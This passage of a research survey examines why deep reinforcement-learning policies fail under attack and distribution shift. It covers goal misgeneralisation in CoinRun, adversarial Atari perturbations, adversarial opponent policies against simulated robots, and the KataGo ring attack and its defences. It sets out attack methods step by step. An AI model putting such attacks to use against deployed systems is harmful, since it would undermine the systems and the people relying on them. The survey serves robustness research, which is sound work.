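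Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO alongside a human that acted at random. They then trained three adversaries for each robot, human figures rewarded with the negative of the robot's reward. An adversary could affect the robot only through its position. The robots came close to the maximum return of 6 with the random human, but with an adversary the average return fell by up to 126 per cent. Typically, the human stayed near a corner and the robot froze on its way to the second box. A fall of 126 per cent from about 5.6 leaves about −1.5, which is what a robot earns if it picks up one box and then stands still until time runs out. Lim and Soh trained five robots but refer to "all three robots" at this point, so it is unclear whether every robot had such a weakness.

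Like the perturbations on Atari, these attacks could transfer: in one case, an adversary trained against one robot lowered another's return by 6.05 points.

The robot could have ignored the human by setting the weights on the human's position to zero. Lim and Soh tracked these weights during training and found that they never reached zero. Ordinary training does little to remove them, because the network can depend on the human's position without losing reward as long as the human stays in places seen in training.

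Lim and Soh then retrained the robots with a human that picked a direction, walked that way for 5 to 15 steps and picked again. A return of 5.6 means that the robot finishes in about 80 steps. In that time, if walls are ignored, this human gets about 30 steps from where it started, compared with about 7 for a human acting at random. Across all 75 pairings of the five retrained robots with the 15 adversaries, the lowest average return was 5.27, and nearly all were above 5.5. The weights on the human's position were still not zero. Lim and Soh hypothesize that the robots had learned to act correctly wherever the human stood.

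The experiment is the most direct evidence that coverage is a cause, because it changed the coverage and kept the input format and the network the same. Its main weakness is that the paper doesn't report whether the team trained new adversaries against the new robots. If they reused the old ones, the result shows only that the old attacks stopped working, and a new adversary might still find others. Wide coverage is also much easier to achieve for one walking figure than for all possible traffic or all possible Go positions.

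### Networks with few active units

A network can be sparse in its activity or in its connections. Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018) studied sparse activity in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*. Their networks have every connection, but only a small share of the units in the last hidden layer respond to any one state.

Sparse activity reduces *interference*, where learning about one state spoils what the network has learned about another. An action value is a weighted sum of the last layer's active units, so an update in one state changes only the weights of the units active there. Another state's value stays the same if it activates none of those units. If it activates many of them, its value changes too, and later targets calculated from that value are wrong.

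Researchers trained networks on experience that covered each task well, froze all but the last layer, and had an agent learn that layer from scratch. On four simple tasks, agents with sparse activity learned reliably, while agents with an ordinary network did badly and on one task learned nothing. In Puddle World, where the agent must avoid puddles on its way to a goal, two distant states shared an average of 8.8 active units out of 256 in the sparse network and 54.0 in the ordinary one. The overlap rose to 142.5 with a penalty that removes connections by driving weights towards zero, so removing connections doesn't by itself make activity sparse.

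An older method, *tile coding*, also did well on all four tasks. It converts a continuous state into a long list of indicators, nearly all of them zero, so it is a sparse encoding. This counts against the idea that such encodings generally make learning unstable. But Liu and colleagues didn't alter any inputs after training, so their results concern the reliability of learning, not robustness to attack.

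### Networks with missing connections

Graesser and colleagues trained DQN agents on Atari games with all the usual weights, 50 per cent of them or 10 per cent, and then added random noise to every pixel. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 30 on a scale from 0 to 255. At the reduced sizes, they compared sparse networks with narrower networks that had about the same number of weights but no missing connections. They picked policies that scored about equally well without noise.

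Under strong noise, smaller networks generally held up better than larger ones, and sparse networks did better on average than dense ones. With 10 per cent of the weights, one of the two sparse training methods beat the dense network in every game tested. With 50 per cent, the dense network was the most robust in Qbert, but the sparse ones did better in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. Weak noise made little difference. These results give no sign that missing connections make policies more brittle, but Graesser and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

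A stronger claim comes from Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*. *Pruning* sets some of a network's weights to zero. They start from the SA-MDP theorem of Zhang and colleagues, with its constant α, and derive this bound:

largest loss of value in any state ≤ α · c · L · ε

L is the product, over all layers, of a measure of the size of each layer's weights, and c depends on how random the actions are. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase L, so pruning cannot raise the bound. The theorem assumes the other weights stay fixed, but if training continues, they may grow and raise L again.

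Reducing the upper bound on the loss doesn't necessarily reduce the loss itself. Suppose two hidden units both copy the input x, and the output is 5x − 5x. The output is always zero, so no attack can change it. If pruning removes the second term, the output becomes 5x, which an attack can easily change. Pruning has lowered L from 10 to 7.1 but raised the network's true sensitivity from 0 to 5. The paper's title therefore claims more than its theorem proves.

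The bound is also at least as loose as the theorem it comes from. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.075 and the paper's action noise (c is about 4), the bound is below the largest possible loss only if L is less than about 0.034. With L that small, the policy's average action would hardly respond to its input.

Pedley and colleagues pruned PPO policies for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah during training, with five runs per setting, and attacked them with random noise, an attack on the estimated value, MAD and Robust Sarsa. In their summary, the pruned policies earned 1.1 to 1.6 times as much return under attack as an unpruned network trained with a robustness penalty. The table gives scores relative to that network for two pruning rules.

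| Task | Weights removed | Average return under attack | Return of the worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | smallest | 1.26 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | random | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Walker2d | smallest | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| Walker2d | random | 1.37 | 1.11 |
| HalfCheetah | smallest | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | random | 1.35 | 0.91 |

Each column uses the pruning level that scored best, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would in a fresh test. The runs also varied widely. On Walker2d, the worst run fell to 0.53 with the rule that removes the smallest weights and to 0.22 with a variant of it. The variant's average was also below 1. Pedley and colleagues say that the gains persist across runs, but these figures do not support that for Walker2d. They also did not test learned attackers such as SA-RL and PA-AD, which are often stronger. Moderate pruning therefore probably helps on average, but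 it may not help a particular policy.

### Which version of the claim stands?

The best-supported version of the claim is that policies are brittle where training covered too few of the possible inputs. Thin coverage explains why the box-carrying robots froze although their inputs were dense, and it explains the mistakes in Go better than untrained weights do. A sparse encoding becomes dangerous when a category is missing from training, because the policy then acts partly on random, untrained weights. The evidence on sparse networks is weaker, but most of it suggests that sparsity makes learning more stable and slightly improves resistance to noise and attacks.

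A designer can easily find missing categories by counting how often each indicator was on during training. A designer would not have found the flaw in the Go programs this way, because every input they needed had been on many times and only the combination was new.

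## Which misleading features do policies learn?

A policy can also fail because it relies on a pattern that predicted reward in training but doesn't predict it in use. For example, in a video game with fixed levels, a practised player reaches each gap in the ground at about the same time on the clock. A policy can then learn to jump at those times instead of when it sees a gap, which works equally well until a new level puts the gaps somewhere else.

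### Irrelevant inputs that track progress

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents learned misleading features in Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the player runs to the right. They trained agents on 47 levels, with reward for distance covered, and tested them on 11 others. The pixels that most influenced the agent's decisions included the timer and the clouds, which scroll backwards as Sonic advances. An agent that received only the scoreboard as input still reached the full training score of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average score on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The gain is modest, perhaps because the clouds and background textures remained visible.

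Song and colleagues call this *observational overfitting*. To study it in isolation, they kept the states, rewards and dynamics of a task the same and changed only what the agent observes:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f produces the useful inputs and is the same on every level, g_θ produces irrelevant inputs and varies with the level θ, and h combines the two. The *generalisation gap* is the average return on the training levels minus the average return over all possible levels.

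A small example shows how the gap arises. Suppose the state is one number s and the best action is 2s. The agent receives s and a second number, which equals s on the training level and −s on a new one. If the policy multiplies these inputs by weights k₁ and k₂ and adds the results, any weights with k₁ + k₂ = 2 give the best action in training. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally and stops at k₁ = k₂ = 1. On the new level, the action is then s − s = 0, whatever the state. If training had also included a level where the second number was −s, the only solution would have been k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 0.

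Song and colleagues gave policies 100 useful and 1,000 irrelevant numbers as input in a standard control problem whose best policy is a weighted sum of its inputs. In each level, the irrelevant numbers were a different random mix of the same 100 state variables. Each policy output has 1,100 weights, and one level fixes only 100 combinations of them, so it takes at least 11 levels to rule out every policy that depends on the irrelevant numbers. In the experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. The team also proved that, in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent from random starting weights always leaves a gap.

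Larger networks often had smaller generalisation gaps. In one test, networks received only the irrelevant half of an image, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. The smallest of three convolutional networks memorised 30 levels but not 50, while the largest, which also generalised best, could not memorise even two. Graesser and colleagues mostly found the opposite under strong random noise, but that noise is unrelated to the state, whereas these irrelevant inputs track it closely.

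A designer who knows which inputs are irrelevant can penalise their weights, but this is harder with images, where irrelevant objects move around. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) therefore randomly swaps neighbouring positions in the network's last convolutional layer during training, to weaken the link between reward and the exact location of background details. The paper reports better generalisation on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels.

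### Habits that create false clues

An agent's own behaviour can also make an input misleading. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* and illustrate it with a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then walks to the right, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. Reaching the goal that matches the signal earns 1 point, reaching the other loses 1 point, and each step loses 0.1. The agent always observes its location but never sees the signal again, so it has to remember the colour.

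Once the agent has learned the shortest routes, it no longer needs to:

1. After a green signal it moves up and follows the upper path, and after a purple signal it moves down and follows the lower one.
2. From the second step on, its location therefore reveals the colour of the signal.
3. A policy that ignores the signal and heads for the goal on its current path loses no reward, so training does nothing to preserve the memory.
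4. In the test maze, a patch of ice makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. A policy that relies on location now goes to the wrong goal.

The observations remain accurate, and the agent could have reached all of these positions in the original maze. Location and colour were correlated only because the agent always took the same two paths.

Suau and colleagues say a policy has confounded the agent's representation of the state if the expected reward or the probabilities of the next state depend on whether the agent reached a situation by following that policy or was placed there. For example, an agent that follows its usual policy to the green goal always earns 1 point there, but an agent placed there after a random signal either earns or loses 1 point, which averages to zero if both colours are equally likely.

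PPO and DQN agents were trained ten times each on this maze and two similar tasks. PPO's return on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agent settled into its usual paths, so extra training made the policy less robust. DQN did equally well with and without ice when it stored its last 100,000 experiences, but its return on the icy maze fell when it stored only 10,000. The larger store still held episodes from earlier, less consistent policies, in which location did not reveal the colour.

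Random actions helped for the same reason. DQN with the small store generalised better when it kept taking random actions 10 per cent of the time, and replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones prevented its decline in the icy maze. Random actions weren't enough in a second task, where the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. During training, the agent always had the key when it was near the door, but in the test it started there without one.

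All three tasks are small grids, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the problem occurs in realistic settings. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five earlier studies that reported forms of it.

*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) directly tests whether policies rely on a misleading input. The state has two numbers, X and Z, and Z is correlated with the reward but doesn't affect it. SAC learned to earn high rewards, but its rewards fell when the experimenters fixed Z at zero and fell further under a larger change. An agent that also learned a model of the environment failed catastrophically under the larger change, because both its policy and its reward predictions relied on Z.

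### A competent agent that heads for the wrong place

In the icy maze, the agent still walks efficiently, but to the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from a loss of skill. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the team moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

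The reward was correct, but in training "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. To define the failure formally, Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable the agent's path is if the agent is trying to maximise some reward, and how probable it is if the agent is following a rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the return is low but the first explanation fits better. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost elsewhere. The calculation is impractical for large environments.

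An agent that runs through the whole level often hits the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Even this small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the policy may have learned almost nothing about the coin.

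More varied training can solve the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find coins anywhere. A maze game needed more variation. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner kept going there until the cheese was spread over quite a large area in training.

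Two other tests show what policies learn when several features predict the reward. An agent trained to reach a yellow line was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, agents collected all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

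The return estimates that PPO learns alongside a policy don't reliably show which goal the policy has learned. In CoinRun, the estimate was high at the end of the level whether or not the coin was visible. When the end wall was made permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 trials, even though the estimate peaked just before the wall. The network producing the estimates had linked reward to the wall, while the policy had learned to keep moving right.

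*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a policy to minimise its worst-case *regret*, the largest shortfall from the best possible return on any level, instead of maximising its average return. Suppose one training level in 10,000 has the coin somewhere else, and an agent that ignores the coin earns nothing there instead of 10 points. Its average return falls by only 0.001 points, so training can easily leave the mistake uncorrected, but its regret on that level is the full 10 points. The paper proves that a policy with nearly the best average return can still misgeneralise in this way, whereas one that nearly minimises worst-case regret cannot. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomised levels, though they didn't always find a policy that minimised worst-case regret.

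### One perturbation for many screens

Attacks may exploit misleading features too. Work on image classifiers introduced the idea of *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for evidence of these features in Atari policies. If an attack exploits a feature that a policy uses on many screens, a perturbation computed on one screen should also work on others.

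Korkmaz calls a direction of change *high-sensitivity* if a small step along it greatly lowers the return while a random step of the same length does not. A linear policy shows how such directions arise. It gives each action a the score ⟨wₐ, s⟩, a weighted sum of the inputs, and picks the action with the highest score. Suppose that over some set of states the best action leads every other by at least c and at most d, that the actions' weight vectors point in clearly different directions and have similar lengths, and that action b earns nothing in many of these states. Now add εw_b to the input:

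1. The score of b rises by ε‖w_b‖², and every other score rises by at most α times as much, where α is below 1 and measures how similar the weight vectors are.
2. With ε = 2d/((1 − α)‖w_b‖²), b gains at least 2d on every other action. No action led it by more than d, so the policy now picks b in all of these states.
3. The effects of a random step of the same length mostly cancel out, as in the earlier linear example, so with enough inputs it almost never changes the choice.

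For example, with 28,224 inputs, perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and d = 0.1, ε is 0.2, which is a typical change of 0.0012 per pixel, or about a third of a grey level. The direction w_b doesn't depend on the state, so the same small change works on every screen in the set. The proposition doesn't cover other games, because a policy for another game has different weights.

Korkmaz tested this on six Atari games with policies trained by a variant of DQN. In one condition, the attacker computed a new perturbation for every frame. In the others, the attacker computed one perturbation on a random frame and added it to every frame of a different episode, either in the same game or in another. The perturbations were small enough that random noise of the same size did little damage. The damage score is 0 for normal play and 1 for a policy that always takes the worst action. One attack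 column in the table uses the Carlini and Wagner method. The rest use an elastic-net method, which favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels.

| Game | New for every frame | One, same game | One, other game | One, other game (Carlini–Wagner) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
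| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

A single elastic-net perturbation applied to every frame of a game always did serious damage, and often did more than a new perturbation for each frame. In JamesBond, the new perturbations pushed the policy towards different actions on different frames, while the single one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped the player from jumping far enough over obstacles. The evidence that policies for different games share misleading features is weaker. With the Carlini and Wagner method, perturbations from another game did no more damage than noise in three of the six games.

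Korkmaz also counted how often each action replaced the original one. In RoadRunner, the two actions that move the player straight left accounted for 28 per cent of the changed decisions, whereas an even spread over the 18 actions would have given them about 11 per cent. In CrazyClimber, one action accounted for 71 per cent, but the player got stuck in one place, so many of those decisions came from nearly identical screens.

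Korkmaz concludes that the games themselves contain correlated non-robust features, which policies learn whatever the training method, and reports that robustly trained agents are sensitive in some of the same directions. The experiments show this shared sensitivity, but they don't test whether a pattern along those directions predicts reward, as the definition of a non-robust feature requires. The shared sensitivity could also come from the networks, which all process images in much the same way. In Pong, transferred perturbations worked on four versions of the agent, but these differed only in how they sampled stored experience and in their final layers. Visual similarity between games doesn't explain the shared sensitivity, because Korkmaz reports in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it was unrelated to how much damage a transferred perturbation did.

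A result on robot controllers is also open to both readings. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) tested policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Under an attack on both cameras, policies for two sets of tasks succeeded 22.2 and 10.0 per cent of the time. The researchers then added to these policies the change in weights that had made a policy for a third set of tasks robust. Their success rates rose to 87.2 and 68.6 per cent. The policies must therefore have had similar weaknesses, but these could come from the network instead of the tasks, because such a transfer only works between networks with the same structure.

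### Do natural and adversarial failures share a cause?

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to compare a policy's sensitive directions under different conditions. For each frame of a run, the method computes the gradient that FGSM uses. It then finds the single direction G that best fits all of these gradients. Repeating this on an altered run gives a second direction, G′, and the two are compared by

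Λ = (mean squared gradient along G′) / (mean squared gradient along G)

where both averages use the gradients from the unaltered run. If that run has two frames with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), the averages along the two axes are 4.5 and 0.5, so G is the first axis. If G′ is the second axis, Λ is 0.5/4.5 = 0.11. A value of 1 means that G′ fits the original gradients as well as G does. The natural changes were blur, rotation, a shift in perspective, compression, and altered brightness and contrast.

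| Game | Second unaltered run | Four attacks | Five natural changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.69 to 0.95 | 0.14 to 0.91 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.10 to 0.39 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 to 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.49 |

Korkmaz concludes that natural shifts bring out different non-robust features from those that attacks bring out. The numbers don't establish this, because Korkmaz compares each altered run only with the unaltered one, never an attack with a natural change. Two altered runs could both score 0.2 whether they share a new direction or have different ones. Rotating the screen also moves the ball and paddle to other pixels, so the sensitive pixels would move even if the policy still relied on the same objects. In Pong, even two unaltered runs scored only 0.49 when compared with each other.

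In the linear example with two inputs, the weight on the irrelevant number causes failure on a new level and also gives an attacker a second input through which to change the action. But in Korkmaz's proposition, w_b is the policy's evidence for action b, which may be legitimate. Even a policy with no misleading features is vulnerable if an attacker can add a little of that evidence across thousands of pixels.

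A policy that ignores every small perturbation could still fail on naturally shifted inputs. In CoinRun, it could run past the moved coin because it follows a simple rule, "go right", that small changes to pixels need not disturb.

Failures under attack and under natural shifts may not always have the same cause. If they did, adversarial training should also help with natural shifts, but *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) agrees with an earlier finding that it can make image classifiers less reliable when the test data differ from the training data.

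## Can an opponent defeat a policy just by behaving oddly?

An attacker needs access to a policy's inputs to alter its observations directly. A pedestrian, for example, can't add noise to a self-driving car's camera image but can step into the road. An *adversarial policy* controls another agent and is trained to make a fixed victim policy fail through legal actions alone. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that such an opponent can win a simulated penalty shoot-out as goalkeeper without ever standing up.

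### Training against a frozen victim

As in SA-RL, the learned attack on observations, the attacker freezes the victim's policy and so faces an ordinary Markov decision process:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(·|s)

T gives the probability of each next state when the adversary takes action a_α and the victim's fixed policy π_ν chooses a_ν. The attacker can again train with PPO, without access to the victim's weights.

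An SA-RL attacker changes the victim's observation directly, but an adversarial policy moves its own body, so it controls only the part of the observation that shows its own behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by *self-play*, in which each robot practises against earlier versions of its opponent. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Its only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

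In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The ordinary blocker, trained by self-play, won 47 per cent of the time. The adversary won 86 per cent of the time while lying on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo wrestling, a player who falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. It beat one victim 88 per cent of the time, usually because the victim fell while trying to tackle it. It won only 62 and 45 per cent of its games against two others, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

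### Hiding the opponent

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary was physically blocking the runner by giving the runner a fixed reading in place of the opponent's true position. This made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent, but the same runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. The loitering human figure froze the box-carrying robots in the same way.

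The number of inputs an adversary controls may also matter. In sumo, the victim observes 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joints but only 15 for a four-legged Ant's, and adversaries did much worse in the Ant version. This fits the linear example, where the effect of the worst change adds up over the inputs. But the victim is also an Ant in that version, and a four-legged robot is harder to topple.

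Gleave and colleagues then tested whether the adversary caused unusual activity in the victim's network. They recorded the outputs of the network's hidden units, 128 numbers per step, over 20,000 steps against an ordinary opponent. They fitted a density model made of 20 overlapping bell-shaped clusters to these outputs and used it to calculate how likely the outputs against other opponents were. The outputs against the adversary were the least likely, and those against an opponent moving at random were only slightly more likely.

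Yet the random opponent won less than 1 per cent of its games in sumo and against the runner. Odd behaviour alone was therefore not enough in those games, and the opponent had to be trained to find the particular behaviour that made the victim fall. In the penalty shoot-out, however, goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all already won 30 to 50 per cent of the time. The density model would also be a poor way to detect adversarial opponents, because in humanoid sumo it rated some ordinary opponents as just as unlikely as the random one.

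After the runner was trained further against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. A new adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first one originally had. But it won by tripping the runner, so the extra training may have removed the weakness that let an opponent win without contact.

### An opponent for a superhuman program

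The robots were less skilled than people, so better training might have removed these failures. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network alone plays at about the level of a weak professional, and the full program becomes superhuman at around 128 *visits* (simulations in its tree search) per move.

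KataGo learned by playing itself and training on the moves of both sides. The adversary's training differed in several ways:

1. It played only against a frozen KataGo and trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. KataGo's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search took these replies from KataGo's network. The attacker therefore had to be able to submit positions to that network, but didn't need its weights.
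3. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to a strong opponent. It began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Later it faced the strongest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules in these tests, a player may get no points for an area that still has enemy stones in it. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo's network, playing without search, estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5 per cent and passed. The adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9 per cent of these games after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo.

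Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but KataGo had trained under these rules and was configured to use them. With a hand-written ban on early passing, KataGo beat this adversary in all 1,000 test games. Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack with the ban in place, and the new adversary exposed a much more serious weakness.

### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The second adversary won in this way:

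1. It placed a small group of stones and let KataGo surround them, so that KataGo's stones joined up into a closed ring.
2. It surrounded the ring from the outside.
3. It filled the empty points next to the ring and captured all of it, having secured enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would see. But its network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

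The table shows how often the adversary, with 600 visits of its own per move, beat KataGo without the ban on passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

The last two figures could each be off by more than 10 points, because they come from only 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer, which is impractical for most uses, and the policy still lost most of its games with that much search.

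More search helps to some extent. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But these positions came from an earlier adversary that had trained against an opponent that used little search. The fully trained adversary set longer traps. KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, up from 6.4. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

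The adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked as a beginner on the public server KGS. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet most amateurs beat the adversary, so Go players can't all be ranked in a single order by who beats whom.

### From a program to a person

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

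Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, did far better by studying the adversary's games and playing the same strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on KGS. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. The strategy also worked against Leela Zero and KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used it against several more programs.

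The attack is therefore a general plan rather than a fixed sequence of moves. Someone could find such a plan by attacking a public program and then use it on a secret one.

### Three defences

The developer of KataGo began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from hand-built positions with a ring attack already under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when that network used only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

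Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied this defence for longer and tested two others. Against KataGo's network from December 2023, a newly trained ring attack won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary won 91 per cent at 512 visits in a new way, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the practice games, and by May 2024 the ring attack's win rate had fallen to 3 per cent and the other attack's to 0. The team then trained another ring attack, which won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

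The second defence trained KataGo and the adversary in turn, instead of using hand-built positions. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that adversary. The adversary then trained against the new KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, KataGo learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary it had trained against, and it didn't forget how to beat the earlier ones. But the last adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

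Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. They won 81 and 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096, so the arms race did make new attacks harder to find when KataGo searched more. It also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the undefended version beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

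The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its layers combine information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A *vision transformer* divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from all of them. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. With enough search, it reached the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary had never trained against a transformer, but it won 2.5 per cent of games against this one at 512 visits. After more training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

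The next table compares old and new attacks on the three defended programs. The compute for each new attack includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defence | Earlier attack's wins (%) | Fresh attack's wins at 65,536 visits (%) | Cost of fresh attack (% of the program's own training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions (May 2024) | 3 (at 4,096 visits) | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds of training | about 3 (at 300 visits) | 42 | 26 |
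| Vision transformer | 2.5 (at 512 visits) | 78 | 467 |

The compute needed to attack the transformer looks high as a share of its training compute because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). KataGo's May 2024 network had trained for about 41,500. Adapting an existing adversary to beat that network took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7 per cent of the network's training compute, so each new attack takes far less compute for someone who already has an old one.

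Repairing a known weakness takes even less compute. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. But someone has to find each attack before KataGo can train against it. Nearly all the successful attacks captured rings, which differed mainly in size and in the shape of the stones inside. Although a person who knows how to stop one can stop them all, KataGo's protection against one kind of ring carried over poorly to others.

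The transformer's failure is evidence against convolution being the cause, but it comes from one 16-layer network, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better. They suspect the cause is self-play, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies it never uses. This explanation fits the evidence, but they did not test it by training a strong Go program without self-play.

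### What superhuman play leaves open

A policy with a high average win rate can still do badly against its worst opponent. As in the CoinRun example, a mistake that matters in very few training games barely lowers the average, so training may leave it uncorrected. An opponent who can create a ring in every game can use such a mistake to beat the policy every time.

Game theory has a measure for this, called *exploitability*:

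exploitability(π) = (best opponent's expected result against π) − (result if both sides play perfectly)

If each player takes each colour equally often, two perfect players would each win half their games. An adversary that beats KataGo 97 per cent of the time therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. The true value may be higher, because training doesn't necessarily find the best opponent. Real self-play covers only a tiny part of the game, so it need not reach an exploitability of zero, as idealised forms of self-play do.

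Robustness should also be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings, because the attacker can only make legal moves and KataGo's training already pitted it against an opponent trying to win. Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better. None of their defended programs met this standard, since an amateur could have stopped the ring attacks by capturing the stones inside.

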